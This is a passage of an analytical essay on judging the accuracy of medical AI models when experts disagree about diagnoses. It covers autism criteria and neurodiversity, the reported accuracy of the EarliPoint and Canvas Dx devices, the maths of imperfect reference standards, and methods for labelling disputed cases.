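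Suppose a clinic diagnoses autism in a 35-year-old woman who has copied other people's manners since school. Someone who accepts ICD-11 will say that her earlier doctors missed it, while Kamp-Becker might say that the criteria have stretched to include her, even if they agree about everything she does and feels. Researchers could estimate how much of the rise in diagnoses comes from changes in the written criteria by applying one fixed set of criteria to records from 2000 and from today, much as the Massachusetts pathologists re-examined old mole samples. Any remaining rise would have another cause, but this would not show which criteria were right.

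### Neurodiversity

Some autistic people reject the idea that autism is a disorder. In a 1993 essay addressed to parents, the autistic activist Jim Sinclair wrote, "There's no normal child hidden behind the autism." The Australian sociologist Judy Singer wrote of "neurological diversity" in 1998, and a movement grew around the idea. Its supporters argue that human brains vary and that no variety is the correct one. They say autistic people suffer largely because others made the rules, such as the expectation of eye contact at a job interview. They apply the social model of disability to the mind, arguing that society should change its expectations instead of training autistic people to seem normal.

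Nicolosi and Dillenburger (2025), in *Neurodiversity*, object that the neurodiversity movement's leaders are mostly articulate adults, while many people with profound autism can't speak, injure themselves and need lifelong care. They quote Singer saying that she had written only about Asperger's and "can't speak for severe autism". They also find it contradictory to blame society for autistic people's problems while insisting that autism is a feature of the brain. As behaviour analysts, they have a stake in the dispute, because they provide the therapy that the movement criticises most.

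The neurodiversity movement's use of the social model is not contradictory, because the model never denied that the difference itself lies in the person. Many of the movement's supporters also say that autism can be disabling, and that accepting autistic people is compatible with treating epilepsy or teaching a child to communicate. They object to therapy that trains children to suppress harmless habits such as hand-flapping. They also object to the labels "high-functioning" and "low-functioning", because people given the first can be denied help and people given the second can be denied a say in their own lives.

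The objection about representation is harder to answer. Someone who can't communicate can't endorse or reject the movement, and parents and autistic adults often disagree about who should speak for them. Nicolosi and Dillenburger suggest keeping the clinical diagnosis for people with high support needs and using "neurodivergent" for people who have no diagnosis and don't need clinical services. If doctors adopted that proposal, many people labeled autistic in today's datasets would lose the label.

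### EarliPoint and the children clinicians were sure about

The FDA (2022), the US regulator of medical devices, put autism diagnosis aids in class II, its middle risk category. Manufacturers must report how well an aid agrees with "a reference method of diagnosis", but the rule does not specify which criteria that method should use.

EarliPoint, from the American company EarliTec Diagnostics, shows a toddler videos of social scenes while a camera records where the child looks. Software compares the child's gaze with what is typical for that age and returns a diagnosis. The FDA cleared it in June 2022 after a trial of children aged 16 to 30 months at six American centres. Expert clinicians diagnosed each child without knowing the device's result and rated how certain they were. The company's summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, defines certainty as a rating above 80%.

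| Children | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 475 | 71.0% (157 of 221) | 80.7% (205 of 254) |
| Clinician certain | 335 | 78.0% (117 of 150) | 85.4% (158 of 185) |
| Clinician uncertain | 140 | 56.3% (40 of 71) | 68.1% (47 of 69) |

One explanation for the gap is that the clinicians misdiagnosed some of the children they were uncertain about, so the trial counted some of the device's correct results as errors. If the device is as accurate for these children as for the others, and its errors are unrelated to the clinicians', it would flag 78.0% of the children who had autism and 14.6% of those who did not. Its apparent sensitivity would then fall to 56.3% if about 34% of the clinicians' 71 autism diagnoses were wrong, because 0.66 × 78.0 + 0.34 × 14.6 is about 56. By the same reasoning, the clinicians would have to be wrong about 27% of the 69 children they judged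 not autistic. Those error rates are high, but a clinician who is 70% sure should be wrong 30% of the time.

The other explanation is that the device does worse on children whose cases are ambiguous. If the clinicians were right about all 140, the device missed 31 of the 71 who had autism and wrongly flagged 22 of the other 69. Both may be partly true, and the trial can't separate them. Researchers would need a second, independent diagnosis of the same children, or another assessment when they were older.

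The figures for all 475 children are a better guide than the higher ones to how often EarliPoint will agree with specialists in a similar clinic. A doctor using the device can't know in advance which children an expert would be sure about. A clinician's certainty also does not guarantee a correct diagnosis, so the higher figures are not the device's "true" accuracy. The figures for all 475 were lower than those in the research that preceded the trial. *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* reports a sensitivity of 81.9% among 711 children and 80.6% among another 361, though it did not track how certain the clinicians were.

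In March 2026 the FDA cleared EarliPoint for children up to the age of seven, with a new "borderline" result for scores near the cut-off. Innolitics' clearance summary, *EarliPoint Assessment*, lists the earlier version's sensitivity as 78.0% and its specificity as 85.4%, based only on cases where the clinician was certain. The new headline figures, a sensitivity of 80.2% and a specificity of 81.3%, come from 676 of 1,064 children. The company left out 252 because the clinician was uncertain and another 136 because their device result was borderline. Counting the borderline children as negative lowers sensitivity to 69.0% and raises specificity to 84.9%. A borderline result makes sense for a doctor who can investigate further, but readers who see only the 80.2% will not know that it excludes more than a third of the children.

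### How often Canvas Dx gives an answer

The FDA authorised Cognoa's Canvas Dx in June 2021 for children aged 18 months to six years whose development worries a parent or doctor. A parent answers questions and uploads two home videos, trained analysts rate the videos, and the child's doctor answers more questions. A model combines all of this into a score. A high score is reported as positive, a low one as negative, and anything in between as "indeterminate".

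The main trial covered 425 children. A specialist examined each child under the DSM-5 criteria, and a second specialist reviewed a video of the examination. If they disagreed, a third decided. Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid* gives the results.

| Device result | Specialists: autism | Specialists: not autism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Indeterminate | 58 | 232 | 290 |
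| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

The device gave no answer for 68% of the children. Among the 135 who got an answer, it agreed with the specialists on 119 (88%), with a sensitivity of 98.4% (63 of 64) and a specificity of 78.9% (56 of 71). 81% of its positive results and 98% of its negative results were correct. The FDA's announcement described the 98.4% as applying to "patients with the condition", but the device gave no answer for 58 of the 122 autistic children in the trial and correctly identified 63 (52%).

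When EarliTec compared the two products in its 2022 application, it used the opposite convention and counted every indeterminate result as an error, which gives Canvas Dx a specificity of 18.5%. That is unfair to Canvas Dx, because a doctor who reads "indeterminate" has not received a wrong diagnosis. The fairest summary gives both the accuracy of the definite results and the share of children who received one.

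That share has risen since the trial, although the studies differ in patients as well as date. In the table below, the primary-care figure comes from *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (2025), the figure for early prescriptions from *An analysis of the real world performance*, and the specialist-clinic figure from *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*.

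| Setting | Children | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|
| Main trial | 425 | 68% |
| Primary care in Missouri | 80 | 48% |
| First prescriptions after authorisation | 254 | 37% |
| Specialist developmental clinic | 28 | 21% |

Cognoa adjusted the cut-offs in 2023 so that the device would give a definite result more often. But the Missouri study used the older cut-offs, so its lower rate of indeterminate results is probably due to differences in the children tested. Clinicians diagnosed autism in 60% of the children in that study, compared with 29% in the trial.

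In Missouri, the device agreed with the clinicians on all 42 children for whom it gave an answer. However, the clinicians saw its answer before making their diagnosis, so this is weak evidence of accuracy. Among the 254 early prescriptions, 92% of positive results and 98% of negative results matched the specialists' judgments. The specialists used the same questionnaires and videos as the device and did not examine the children. Their agreement shows that the device interprets this material much as a specialist would, but both could be wrong if the material is misleading.

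Specialists also disagreed with each other in the main trial. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) reports that the second specialist agreed with the one who had examined the child 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, the third specialist sided against the examining specialist 57% of the time, so the panel overruled the examining specialist for about 12% of the children. Examining specialists had called themselves at least somewhat certain about 95% of the children, so they must have been outvoted on some of these. This is a reason not to treat EarliPoint's "certain" cases as settled.

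The trial gives little sign that the device tended to return indeterminate results for the children specialists were less sure about. Among autistic children, the examining specialist was completely certain in 71% of cases with a positive result and 64% of those with an indeterminate result, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 15 children the device wrongly classified as autistic, five had a specialist who also thought they were autistic.

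### A model trained on older criteria

Cognoa's early research started from established diagnostic tools. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* reports that the company could classify autism with 99.9% accuracy using 7 of the 93 questions in a standard parent interview. If the interview's score supplied the labels, the model mostly had to learn the scoring rule, much as a diabetes model would if it were given the patient's HbA1c. The interview also reflects its designers' idea of autism, which predates DSM-5.

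Whether such a model would identify the six-year-old girl as autistic depends on which older diagnoses its developers counted as autism. A model trained on DSM-III labels would learn to associate autism with severe language problems, and would probably classify her as not autistic. With DSM-IV labels, she would be a positive example only if the developers included Asperger's disorder as well as autistic disorder. If they included only autistic disorder, the model would learn to classify children like her as not autistic, and a test against DSM-5 diagnoses would count each of those results as a miss. Her distress at noise might not help the model identify her either, since it was not a DSM-IV symptom and records from that time may not mention it.

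Results from the Canvas Dx trial suggest that the device would have the most trouble with children whose signs are subtler. DSM-5 grades autism by how much support the person needs, from level 1 ("requiring support") to level 3 ("requiring very substantial support"). The device gave a positive result to 44 of the 65 autistic children graded level 3 for social communication, 18 of the 51 at level 2 and 1 of the 5 at level 1. It was therefore most likely to give a positive result to the children whom almost any edition of the manual would include. Because only five children were at level 1, the trial provides little evidence about the group that broader criteria have added.

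Since April 2025, Cognoa has been allowed to retrain Canvas Dx and move its cut-offs without a new application, under an FDA-approved plan (Innolitics' *Canvas Dx* sets out the terms). A retrained model would follow specialists' current practice. If that practice has drifted, as Croce and Fusaro believe, the model will drift too, but its measured accuracy will stay high because the specialists also supply the reference standard.

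Some models can't be updated this way because nobody knows which criteria their labels are based on. *Artificial Intelligence in Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnosis* (Mohammadi, Shahrokhi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies of models that detect autism from photographs of children's faces, with reported accuracies of up to 99%. Fourteen of the studies took their photographs from Kaggle, a public site for sharing data. A photograph labelled "autistic" doesn't show who made the diagnosis, when, or by which criteria.

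### Scores of support needs

Developers could predict how much help a child needs instead of whether the child is autistic. Small disagreements would then matter less. EarliPoint already computes a score that usually falls between −30 and +30, then reports "consistent with autism" at 0 or below and "not consistent" above 3. Children who score 0 and 4 get opposite results although their gaze was nearly the same, while a child who scores −25 gets the same result as the child at 0.

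A yes-or-no autism label also leaves out the needs of children who are not autistic. In the Canvas Dx trial, 263 of the 303 children without autism had another developmental or behavioural condition. These included all 15 children whom the device wrongly classified as autistic, and Megerian and colleagues suggest that those 15 could benefit from similar early help. If the device were judged against a support score instead, some of those errors might count as correct.

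EarliPoint also estimates each child's social disability, verbal ability and nonverbal ability. In the smaller of the two earlier studies, the social index accounted for about 52% of the variation in ADOS scores, or 69% after the researchers corrected for measurement error in the ADOS. But the ADOS measures how visible a child's autistic behaviour is, which can differ from how much help the child needs. A child with mild signs may need constant help because of an intellectual disability, while a child with obvious signs may manage well at an understanding school.

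Measures of everyday skills come closer to measuring need, but they have problems too. The National Academies record one expert's objection that the widely used Vineland-3 is inadequate for planning behavioural therapy or tracking its progress. Kamp-Becker notes that researchers have questioned the validity of DSM-5's support levels. Need also changes with the surroundings, so a child's need score could rise as soon as they move to a noisier classroom. That is reasonable for a school deciding how many assistants to hire, but it makes the score a poor target for a model given only a video of the child at home.

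A score of support needs would still require a cut-off when a service is limited, and it does not show what kind of help to give. A deaf child and an autistic child may both be unable to follow speech and need equally intensive support, but the deaf child may need a teacher who signs and the autistic child one who knows how to teach communication to autistic children. The score is the better target for deciding how much help a child should get, but the family would still need a diagnosis to know which help to ask for.

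## What an accuracy figure means when the reference standard is disputed

EarliPoint scored lower on children whose clinicians were unsure, and one explanation was that the clinicians had misdiagnosed some of them. Errors in the reference standard can lower any model's score. If researchers know how often the reference standard is wrong, and whether the model tends to be wrong about the same people, they can work out how far the measured score is from the true one.

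### A good model and a flawed standard

Suppose 1,000 people in a group of 10,000 have a condition. A model is 90% sensitive and 90% specific, and the reference standard, perhaps a panel of doctors, is 80% sensitive and 95% specific. Assume also that the two err independently given a person's true state, so the model is no more likely to miss an ill person if the panel missed them, or to flag a healthy person if the panel did.

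| True state and model's output | Standard: condition present | Standard: condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged by the model | 720 | 180 |
| Ill, missed by the model | 80 | 20 |
| Healthy, flagged by the model | 45 | 855 |
| Healthy, cleared by the model | 405 | 7,695 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 |

The researchers cannot tell who is really ill, so they compare the model with the standard. The model flagged 720 + 45 = 765 of the standard's 1,250 cases, so they report a sensitivity of 61%. It cleared 20 + 7,695 = 7,715 of the 8,750 non-cases, so they report a specificity of 88%.

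The model failed to flag 485 of the 1,250 people the standard labeled as having the condition, but it was right about 405 of them, who were healthy. Because the condition is uncommon, the standard's 5% error rate among healthy people makes more than a third of its cases false. Even a perfect model would appear only 64% sensitive, because it would flag just the 800 true cases among the 1,250.

For the general formula, let *p* be the true prevalence, *a* and *b* the model's sensitivity and specificity, and *s* and *t* those of the standard. Then:

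- measured sensitivity = [*p* × *s* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *t*) × (1 − *b*)] ÷ [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *t*)]
- measured specificity = [*p* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*) × *t* × *b*] ÷ [*p* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*) × *t*]

The first formula gives the fraction of cases, as defined by the reference standard, that the model flags. The second gives the fraction of non-cases, under the same standard, that the model does not flag.

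Researchers can also estimate a test's true accuracy from its apparent accuracy if they know how sensitive and specific the reference standard is. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives the equations. It was prompted by a brain scan for dementia with Lewy bodies that researchers had scored against criteria known to be only 83% sensitive. In an invented study of 110 patients, a test appears 76% sensitive and 80% specific. The corrected figures are 91% and 86% if the standard is 90% sensitive and 85% specific, but 85% and 100% if the standard is 75% sensitive and 90% specific.

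That 100% is rounded. Solving the equations exactly gives a specificity of 101.5%, which is impossible, so either chance has distorted the counts or one of the assumptions is wrong. Corrections of this kind require knowing the standard's own accuracy, and *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* adds that the errors must be independent.

### When the model copies the standard

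A model that has learned to reproduce the reference standard exactly flags the same 1,250 people and clears the same 8,750, so its measured sensitivity and specificity are both 100%. It still misses 200 of the 1,000 people who are ill, and 450 of the people it flags are healthy. A model that classified everyone correctly would score lower, with a measured sensitivity of 64%.

A test's measured accuracy is also inflated when it partly shares the reference standard's errors. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the standard detects half of all cases and never raises a false alarm, while the test detects 80%. If their errors are independent, the test's measured sensitivity is the correct 80%. If their results in ill people have a correlation of 0.4, it rises to 96%, because measured sensitivity counts only the cases the standard detects,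 and the test is now more likely to detect those.

Sherwin considers it reasonable to assume that a test's errors are independent of the standard's when the two work by different mechanisms. That assumption is much less reasonable for a model trained on radiologists' readings and then tested against radiologists' readings of the same kind of image. Both will miss a tumour hidden behind the heart, and the model will have learned any habits its labellers shared. These shared errors make measured accuracy too high. Random errors have the opposite effect, and *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* finds that when a test and its reference both depend on unreliable expert readings, measured sensitivity and specificity come out too low. A published score can reflect both effects, and the score alone does not show which is larger.

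Baltay and colleagues warned that shared errors could distort their study of students reading knee X-rays, since a student who accepts the AI classifier's mistake is marked correct if the dataset's label contains the same mistake. Their results showed no sign of this. On the 28 images that the panel graded differently from the dataset, the classifier matched the dataset 61% of the time, compared with 82% on the other images. But they had chosen the images to contain a fixed mix of classifier errors, so these rates are weak evidence of how such models usually behave.

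Scored against the dataset's labels, seeing the classifier's advice raised students' accuracy by 7.7 points on the 23 X-rays that the panel of radiologists graded uncertain, and by 2.5 points on the rest. On those 23 images, the advice moved students towards the dataset's answer when the radiologists thought neither answer was clearly right.

### Which model comes first

A flawed standard does less harm if it lowers every model's score similarly, because a hospital choosing between two models mainly needs to know which is better. The standard's errors have roughly this effect when they are independent of the models' errors. One measure of accuracy is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. In the worked example, the standard multiplies this measure by 0.617 for every model whose errors are independent of its own. The model's true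 value of 0.80 is therefore measured as 0.49, but the order of such models stays the same. AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, for example from 0.90 to about 0.75. Apart from chance, the order on these measures changes only if the standard's errors match some models' errors more than others'.

Studies that correct clear labeling errors mostly find that models' scores change but their rankings change little. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined labels on difficult sets of ordinary photographs. Accepting corrected labels raised the accuracy of the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%. Under stricter scoring, the top ten models moved at most two places in the ranking.

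*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, which tests how well language models calculate medical scores from patients' notes. An earlier language model had helped to write the answers, and at least 27% of those in the test set were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. One question applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. Scoring against the original answers understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points.

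Bad labels also produced a worse model. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small language model on the original answers and another on recalculated ones, then tested both on 50 cases that physicians had worked out themselves. The first averaged 38% accuracy and the second 52%. The gap is probably smaller on typical cases, because the 50 came from those where the two sets of answers differed most.

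The ranking of models changes more when researchers change what the labels record. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) collected 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge hospitals with their written reports. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports, and labelled the reports without seeing the images. The two sets of labels can differ without anyone making a mistake, because whoever wrote the report knew something of the patient's history. Switching label sets changed the ranking, and for some conditions the best model under one set did badly under the other.

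In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) kept the same annotators but counted an image that six of ten experts called positive as 0.6 of a case, instead of treating the majority as unanimous. On several chest X-ray tasks, an older network, VGG-16, then overtook newer ones. They compared only a few networks on most tasks, and nobody has shown that choosing a network by the new ranking would be better for patients.

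The choice of judge also matters, because a judge that shares a model's errors will not mark them down. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and language models rated the same AI answers to doctors' questions. The AI judges generally agreed with the specialists about which model was best, but not about how the others ranked. One of them, GPT-5.5, strongly preferred its own answers, and on average its rankings had a slight negative correlation with the specialists'.

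### What "outperforms doctors" can mean

Suppose a doctor, like the first model in the worked example, is 90% sensitive and 90% specific. Scored against the panel, the doctor gets 61% for sensitivity and 88% for specificity, while the model that copies the panel gets 100% on both. A paper could report that AI beat the doctor on both measures. But the doctor finds 900 of the 1,000 ill people and the model finds 800, although the doctor raises twice as many false alarms.

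When doctors supply the labels, "outperforms doctors" means that the model agrees with those labels more often than other doctors do. A panel's consensus usually has a lower error rate than its average member, so a model that matches the consensus may well be more accurate than any one of them. But a model that has learned the panel's particular habits would get the same score. Fytas and colleagues suggest that earlier chest X-ray models may have sometimes beaten groups of radiologists partly because they matched one labelling convention.

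"Clinician-level" claims have a similar weakness. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well language models answer health questions, uses GPT-4.1 as a grader. Its developers reported that GPT-4.1 reached clinician-level agreement. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) examines 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged whether an answer was factually correct. All three agreed on 3,380, or 66%. Suppose they were right about those. If GPT-4.1 was wrong about all the others, it was 66% accurate and the clinicians about 88%. If it was right about all the others, it was 100% accurate and the clinicians 78.5%. Neither extreme is likely, but both produce the same agreement figures.

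A stronger claim about accuracy needs a reference standard independent of the doctors being compared with the system, such as a biopsy result when the task is reading scans, or what later happened to the patient. The test of Google's system on old British mammograms came closer to this standard because it counted cancers that human readers had missed and that appeared later.

### When there is no true state to recover

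The worked example assumes that 1,000 of the 10,000 people really have the condition. Under that assumption, the formulas can correct for a panel that misjudges some people, but not for one that uses a different definition, because that panel has not made a mistake. A 72-year-old with amyloid in her brain and a normal memory cannot be placed in the "ill" or "healthy" rows until someone chooses the criteria for Alzheimer's disease.

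When the reference standard is disputed, a model has a separate accuracy figure for each definition, as with the sepsis model that had a different AUROC under each of three rules. Averaging the figures would not help, because choosing the weights would require a judgment about which rule matters most.

Doctors also disagree when they grade language models. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), two clinicians scored the same 100 AI answers to questions about patients' records. One accepted an answer if its core matched the reference and passed 26%, while the other required complete agreement and passed 13%. One disputed answer named one of five recommended cancer screenings, which is correct only if a partial list is acceptable.

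Written guidelines do not always settle disputes over the reference standard. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI system flagged possible problems. Three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but showed only slight to fair agreement about which flags were meaningful, so the system's accuracy depended on whose judgments the researchers used as the reference.

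### What makes a medical model right

On the most familiar view, a diagnosis is right if it matches the facts about whether the patient has the disease, so a model can be right even when every doctor disagrees with it. This view works well for type 1 diabetes, in which the body has lost the cells that make insulin. It works less well if a disease is partly a convention. *The poverty of diagnostic essentialism* (Rohlfsen and Parsons, 2025) argues that AI is pushing medicine away from the belief that diseases have fixed essences and towards diagnoses drawn from changing patterns in data.

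In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) draws on the science of measurement for a more careful version of the view that accuracy is closeness to fact. Physicists define the second by an undisturbed caesium atom. No laboratory can provide such an atom, and the world's best clocks tick at slightly different rates. Physicists therefore estimate how far each clock departs from the definition, rather than choosing one clock and counting how often the others match it.

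Tal thinks a model can match perfectly accurate labels and still be inaccurate about what its users want to know. His example is a project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk of death, because doctors had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment made them less likely to die. The records of deaths were accurate, but the doctors needed to know each patient's risk if everyone received the same care.

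Developers have a good reason to write down the target before collecting labels. Doing so does not settle a disputed diagnosis, because doctors have no shared definition of sepsis comparable to physicists' definition of the second. Tal accepts that patients, doctors and insurers may specify the same target differently, and wants developers to consult them.

Gitau judges accuracy by the professional standard. He draws on Ludwik Fleck, who argued in 1935 that scientific facts take shape within communities that share instruments, training and habits of thought. On this view, a model that is 94% accurate at identifying plasma cells agrees with a particular consensus 94% of the time, and that consensus may change. This account fits most accuracy figures better than the correspondence view does.

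If a model is right whenever it agrees with the reference standard, then a model that diagnosed homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1970 would have been right, because psychiatry classified it as one at the time. Gitau's view allows the standard to be revised, but the people revising it need some reason to think it was wrong, and agreement with the standard cannot give them one.

The source of the professional standard also matters. Kaul and Khurshid tested a method that checks exam questions against official drug labels. Their question concerned a real patient whose inflamed pancreas had recovered after doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, for a use the label did not cover. The automated check approved "ineffective" as the correct answer. One patient is weak evidence that a drug works, but a model that used her case to answer "effective, with low certainty" would have been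 marked wrong.

### Judging models by what happens to patients

In *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning*, Starke, De Clercq and Elger (2021) propose judging models by their usefulness to patients. They build on William James, who held that calling an idea true means the same as calling it useful, and on the philosopher Hasok Chang, who counts a statement as true if people need it to carry out an activity that achieves its aims. On Chang's account, wishing does not make a statement true, because actions that ignore how the world works tend to fail.

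Starke and colleagues use schizophrenia and lupus as their main examples. American psychiatrists have diagnosed schizophrenia too readily in Black patients with symptoms of mood disorders, and a model trained on their records would learn to do the same. Lupus, an immune disease, really is more common in people of African, Asian or Hispanic descent. Nobody fully understands the cause of either disease, so it can be hard to tell from the data which differences between groups come from bias. Starke and colleagues would compare a model that uses ethnicity with one that does not, and prefer the one that leaves patients in each group better off.

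Kaul and Khurshid also want developers to test models against what happened to real patients after treatment. They found only 16 reusable tests of treatment decisions that did this among 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models.

Patient outcomes allow a comparison between models built on different definitions. A hospital group could randomly assign some wards to alerts from a model trained on Sepsis-3 and others to alerts from a model trained on SEP-1, then count deaths from any cause among all patients, without having to decide which rule identifies real sepsis.

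The proposal to judge diagnoses by patient outcomes is less convincing as a theory of truth. A model that told healthy smokers they had early lung disease might persuade many of them to quit, but its diagnoses would still be false. A correct diagnosis of an untreatable disease may not change any outcome that a trial measures, although the patient may badly want to know. One can use outcomes to choose between models without accepting that a diagnosis is true because it is useful.

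Choosing which outcomes to measure also requires value judgments. For schizophrenia, researchers could count hospital stays, symptom scores, how many patients stop taking their drugs, or how patients say they feel. A heavily sedating drug might keep people out of hospital but make their lives worse. Starke and colleagues raise this objection and accept that the choice will always be open to debate. They also worry that a model could benefit most patients while harming a minority, and suggest a rule from the philosopher John Rawls that gives priority to the people who are worst off. Applying that rule requires deciding who those people are. Starke and colleagues ask researchers to state which benefits they measured and how, so that patients and doctors can judge whether those are the benefits they care about.

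## Ways to label data when experts or definitions disagree

Even when a developer knows what a model is for, someone has to label each patient, including those on whom experts disagree. Suppose eight pathologists examine a skin lesion separately, as the German panel did for 792 lesions, and five call it melanoma while three call it a mole. The table shows the result of each common labelling method for this lesion.

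| Method | Label for the lesion |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Melanoma |
| Adjudication | Melanoma or mole, depending on the discussion |
| Soft label | 0.625 melanoma, 0.375 mole |
| Dawid–Skene algorithm | A probability of melanoma, which could be 99% or 3% |
| Intermediate class | Uncertain |
| Abstention | None |
| Later outcome | Whether the melanoma returned or killed the patient |
| Several definitions | For example, melanoma under a broad definition and mole under a strict one |

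### Majority vote

The developer records the experts' most common answer. This is easy and removes most individual mistakes, but a lesion that splits eight experts 5–3 gets the same label as one on which all eight agree.

A simple majority is only one possible cut-off. The skin lesion would be labelled melanoma with any cut-off up to five votes, but not with a cut-off of six or more. In *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies*, Wong, Tang and colleagues (2022) had five neuropathologists label 20,099 images of brain tissue for three kinds of amyloid deposit. They then made five sets of labels, counting a deposit as present if at least one expert had marked it, at least two, and so on up to all five. The choice of cut-off matters most when experts often disagree, as they did about cored plaques, which are deposits with a dense centre. Of the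 images that at least one expert marked as showing a cored plaque, 44% were marked by only one expert and 11% by all five.

The researchers trained networks on each expert's labels and on each combined set, then tested each network on the kind of labels it was trained on. Networks trained on combined labels averaged an AUPRC of 0.73 for cored plaques, compared with 0.67 for networks trained on one expert's labels. For deposits in blood vessel walls, the figures were 0.54 and 0.48, and for the common diffuse plaques, both were 0.98.

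The combined-label networks also matched the individual experts' labels better on average, which surprised the researchers. This is less surprising given that they scored each single-expert network against all five experts when it had learned from only one. The result is good evidence that combined labels help a model agree with experts it has not learned from, but it does not show that those labels are closer to the truth.

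### Adjudication

In adjudication, raters first read each case alone. They then settle disputed cases through discussion, or a senior colleague decides. Discussion can correct mistakes, such as when one pathologist points out dividing cells that the others missed. Wong and colleagues note that adjudication takes a lot of experts' time and that social pressures can bias the result. For example, a junior pathologist may defer to a famous one. The knee radiologists described earlier sometimes reached different final answers for X-rays that had received the same set of initial grades.

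Gonzalez, Saha and colleagues (2023) defend consensus labels in *Seeing the random forest through the decision trees*. Pathologists write the diagnostic criteria for other pathologists to apply, so the researchers doubt that any source is more reliable than pathologists' opinions on whether tissue meets them. That is a good reason to trust a panel applying agreed criteria, but it doesn't help when the panel members disagree about the criteria.

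### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of raters who chose each answer. If five of eight raters call a lesion melanoma, its soft label for melanoma is 5/8 = 0.625. Suppose the model gives the lesion a probability *q* of being melanoma. Under the majority label, the training penalty is −log *q*, which keeps shrinking as *q* approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty. Under the soft label, the penalty is −0.625 log *q* − 0.375 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* is 0.625.

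A developer whose software accepts only one label per case can get a similar effect by feeding in the votes one at a time. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes training a model on the data eight times, with the lesion labelled melanoma five times and mole three times, in random order.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets: everyday photographs, pairs of sentences in which one may follow from the other, and judgements of politeness. Models trained on soft labels were at least as accurate on every dataset. The KL divergence between their probabilities and the raters' actual split was 32% lower on average, and their uncertainty also matched the raters' more closely.

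None of these tasks is medical. Lionetti and colleagues, whose work on scoring chest X-ray models against vote shares was discussed earlier, wrote in 2025 that evidence that training on uncertain labels improves results had yet to be collected. For scoring, however, they found that model rankings were more stable under soft scores than under ordinary ones when they resampled the annotations.

However, a soft AUROC can be below 1 even when a model ranks every case as well as possible, so comparing it with an ordinary AUROC would be a mistake. Suppose a model ranks three lesions in the best possible order: one that all eight pathologists called melanoma, then the disputed one, then one that all eight called a mole. In the soft AUROC that Lionetti and colleagues use, the disputed lesion counts as 0.625 of a case and 0.375 of a non-case, and the total is 2 / (1.625 × 1.375) = 0.90. The score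 is below 1 because no ranking can put one part of a lesion above the other, so 0.90 is the best possible score for these lesions.

Soft labels are also expensive because each image needs several raters, and even eight raters give only a rough estimate. If five of eight pathologists call a lesion melanoma, the share of all pathologists who would do so could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 86%. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) describes a cheaper approach, asking a few raters how probable each answer is, but notes that people find it hard to give accurate probabilities.

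### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Majority votes and soft labels count every rater equally. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that gives more weight to raters who seem more reliable, without needing to know any correct answers. For a set of lesions that the same pathologists have read, it works like this:

1. Use each lesion's vote share as a first guess at the probability that it is melanoma.
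2. Treat those guesses as correct, and estimate how common melanoma is and how sensitive and specific each pathologist is.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability for each lesion.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the algorithm has estimated that 30% of the lesions are melanomas and that all eight pathologists are 80% sensitive and 90% specific. A vote for melanoma is 8 times as likely if the lesion is a melanoma as if it is a mole (80% against 10%), and a vote for mole is 0.22 times as likely (20% against 90%). Five votes for melanoma and three for mole therefore multiply the odds of melanoma by 8⁵ × 0.22³, or about 360. The starting odds were 3 to 7, so the final odds are about 154 to 1, a probability of 99%.

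Now suppose the five who voted for melanoma often do so when most of their colleagues disagree, so the algorithm estimates their sensitivity at 90% and their specificity at 60%. The other three have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The same 5–3 vote then gives a probability of melanoma of about 3%.

The 99% is probably too high. The algorithm assumes that pathologists make their errors independently, but people who trained together may misread the same lesion for the same reason, and five such votes are weaker evidence than five independent ones. The algorithm also has only the raters' votes to estimate the correct label from. If most of them use an outdated definition, it will rate the one who has adopted the new definition as unreliable.

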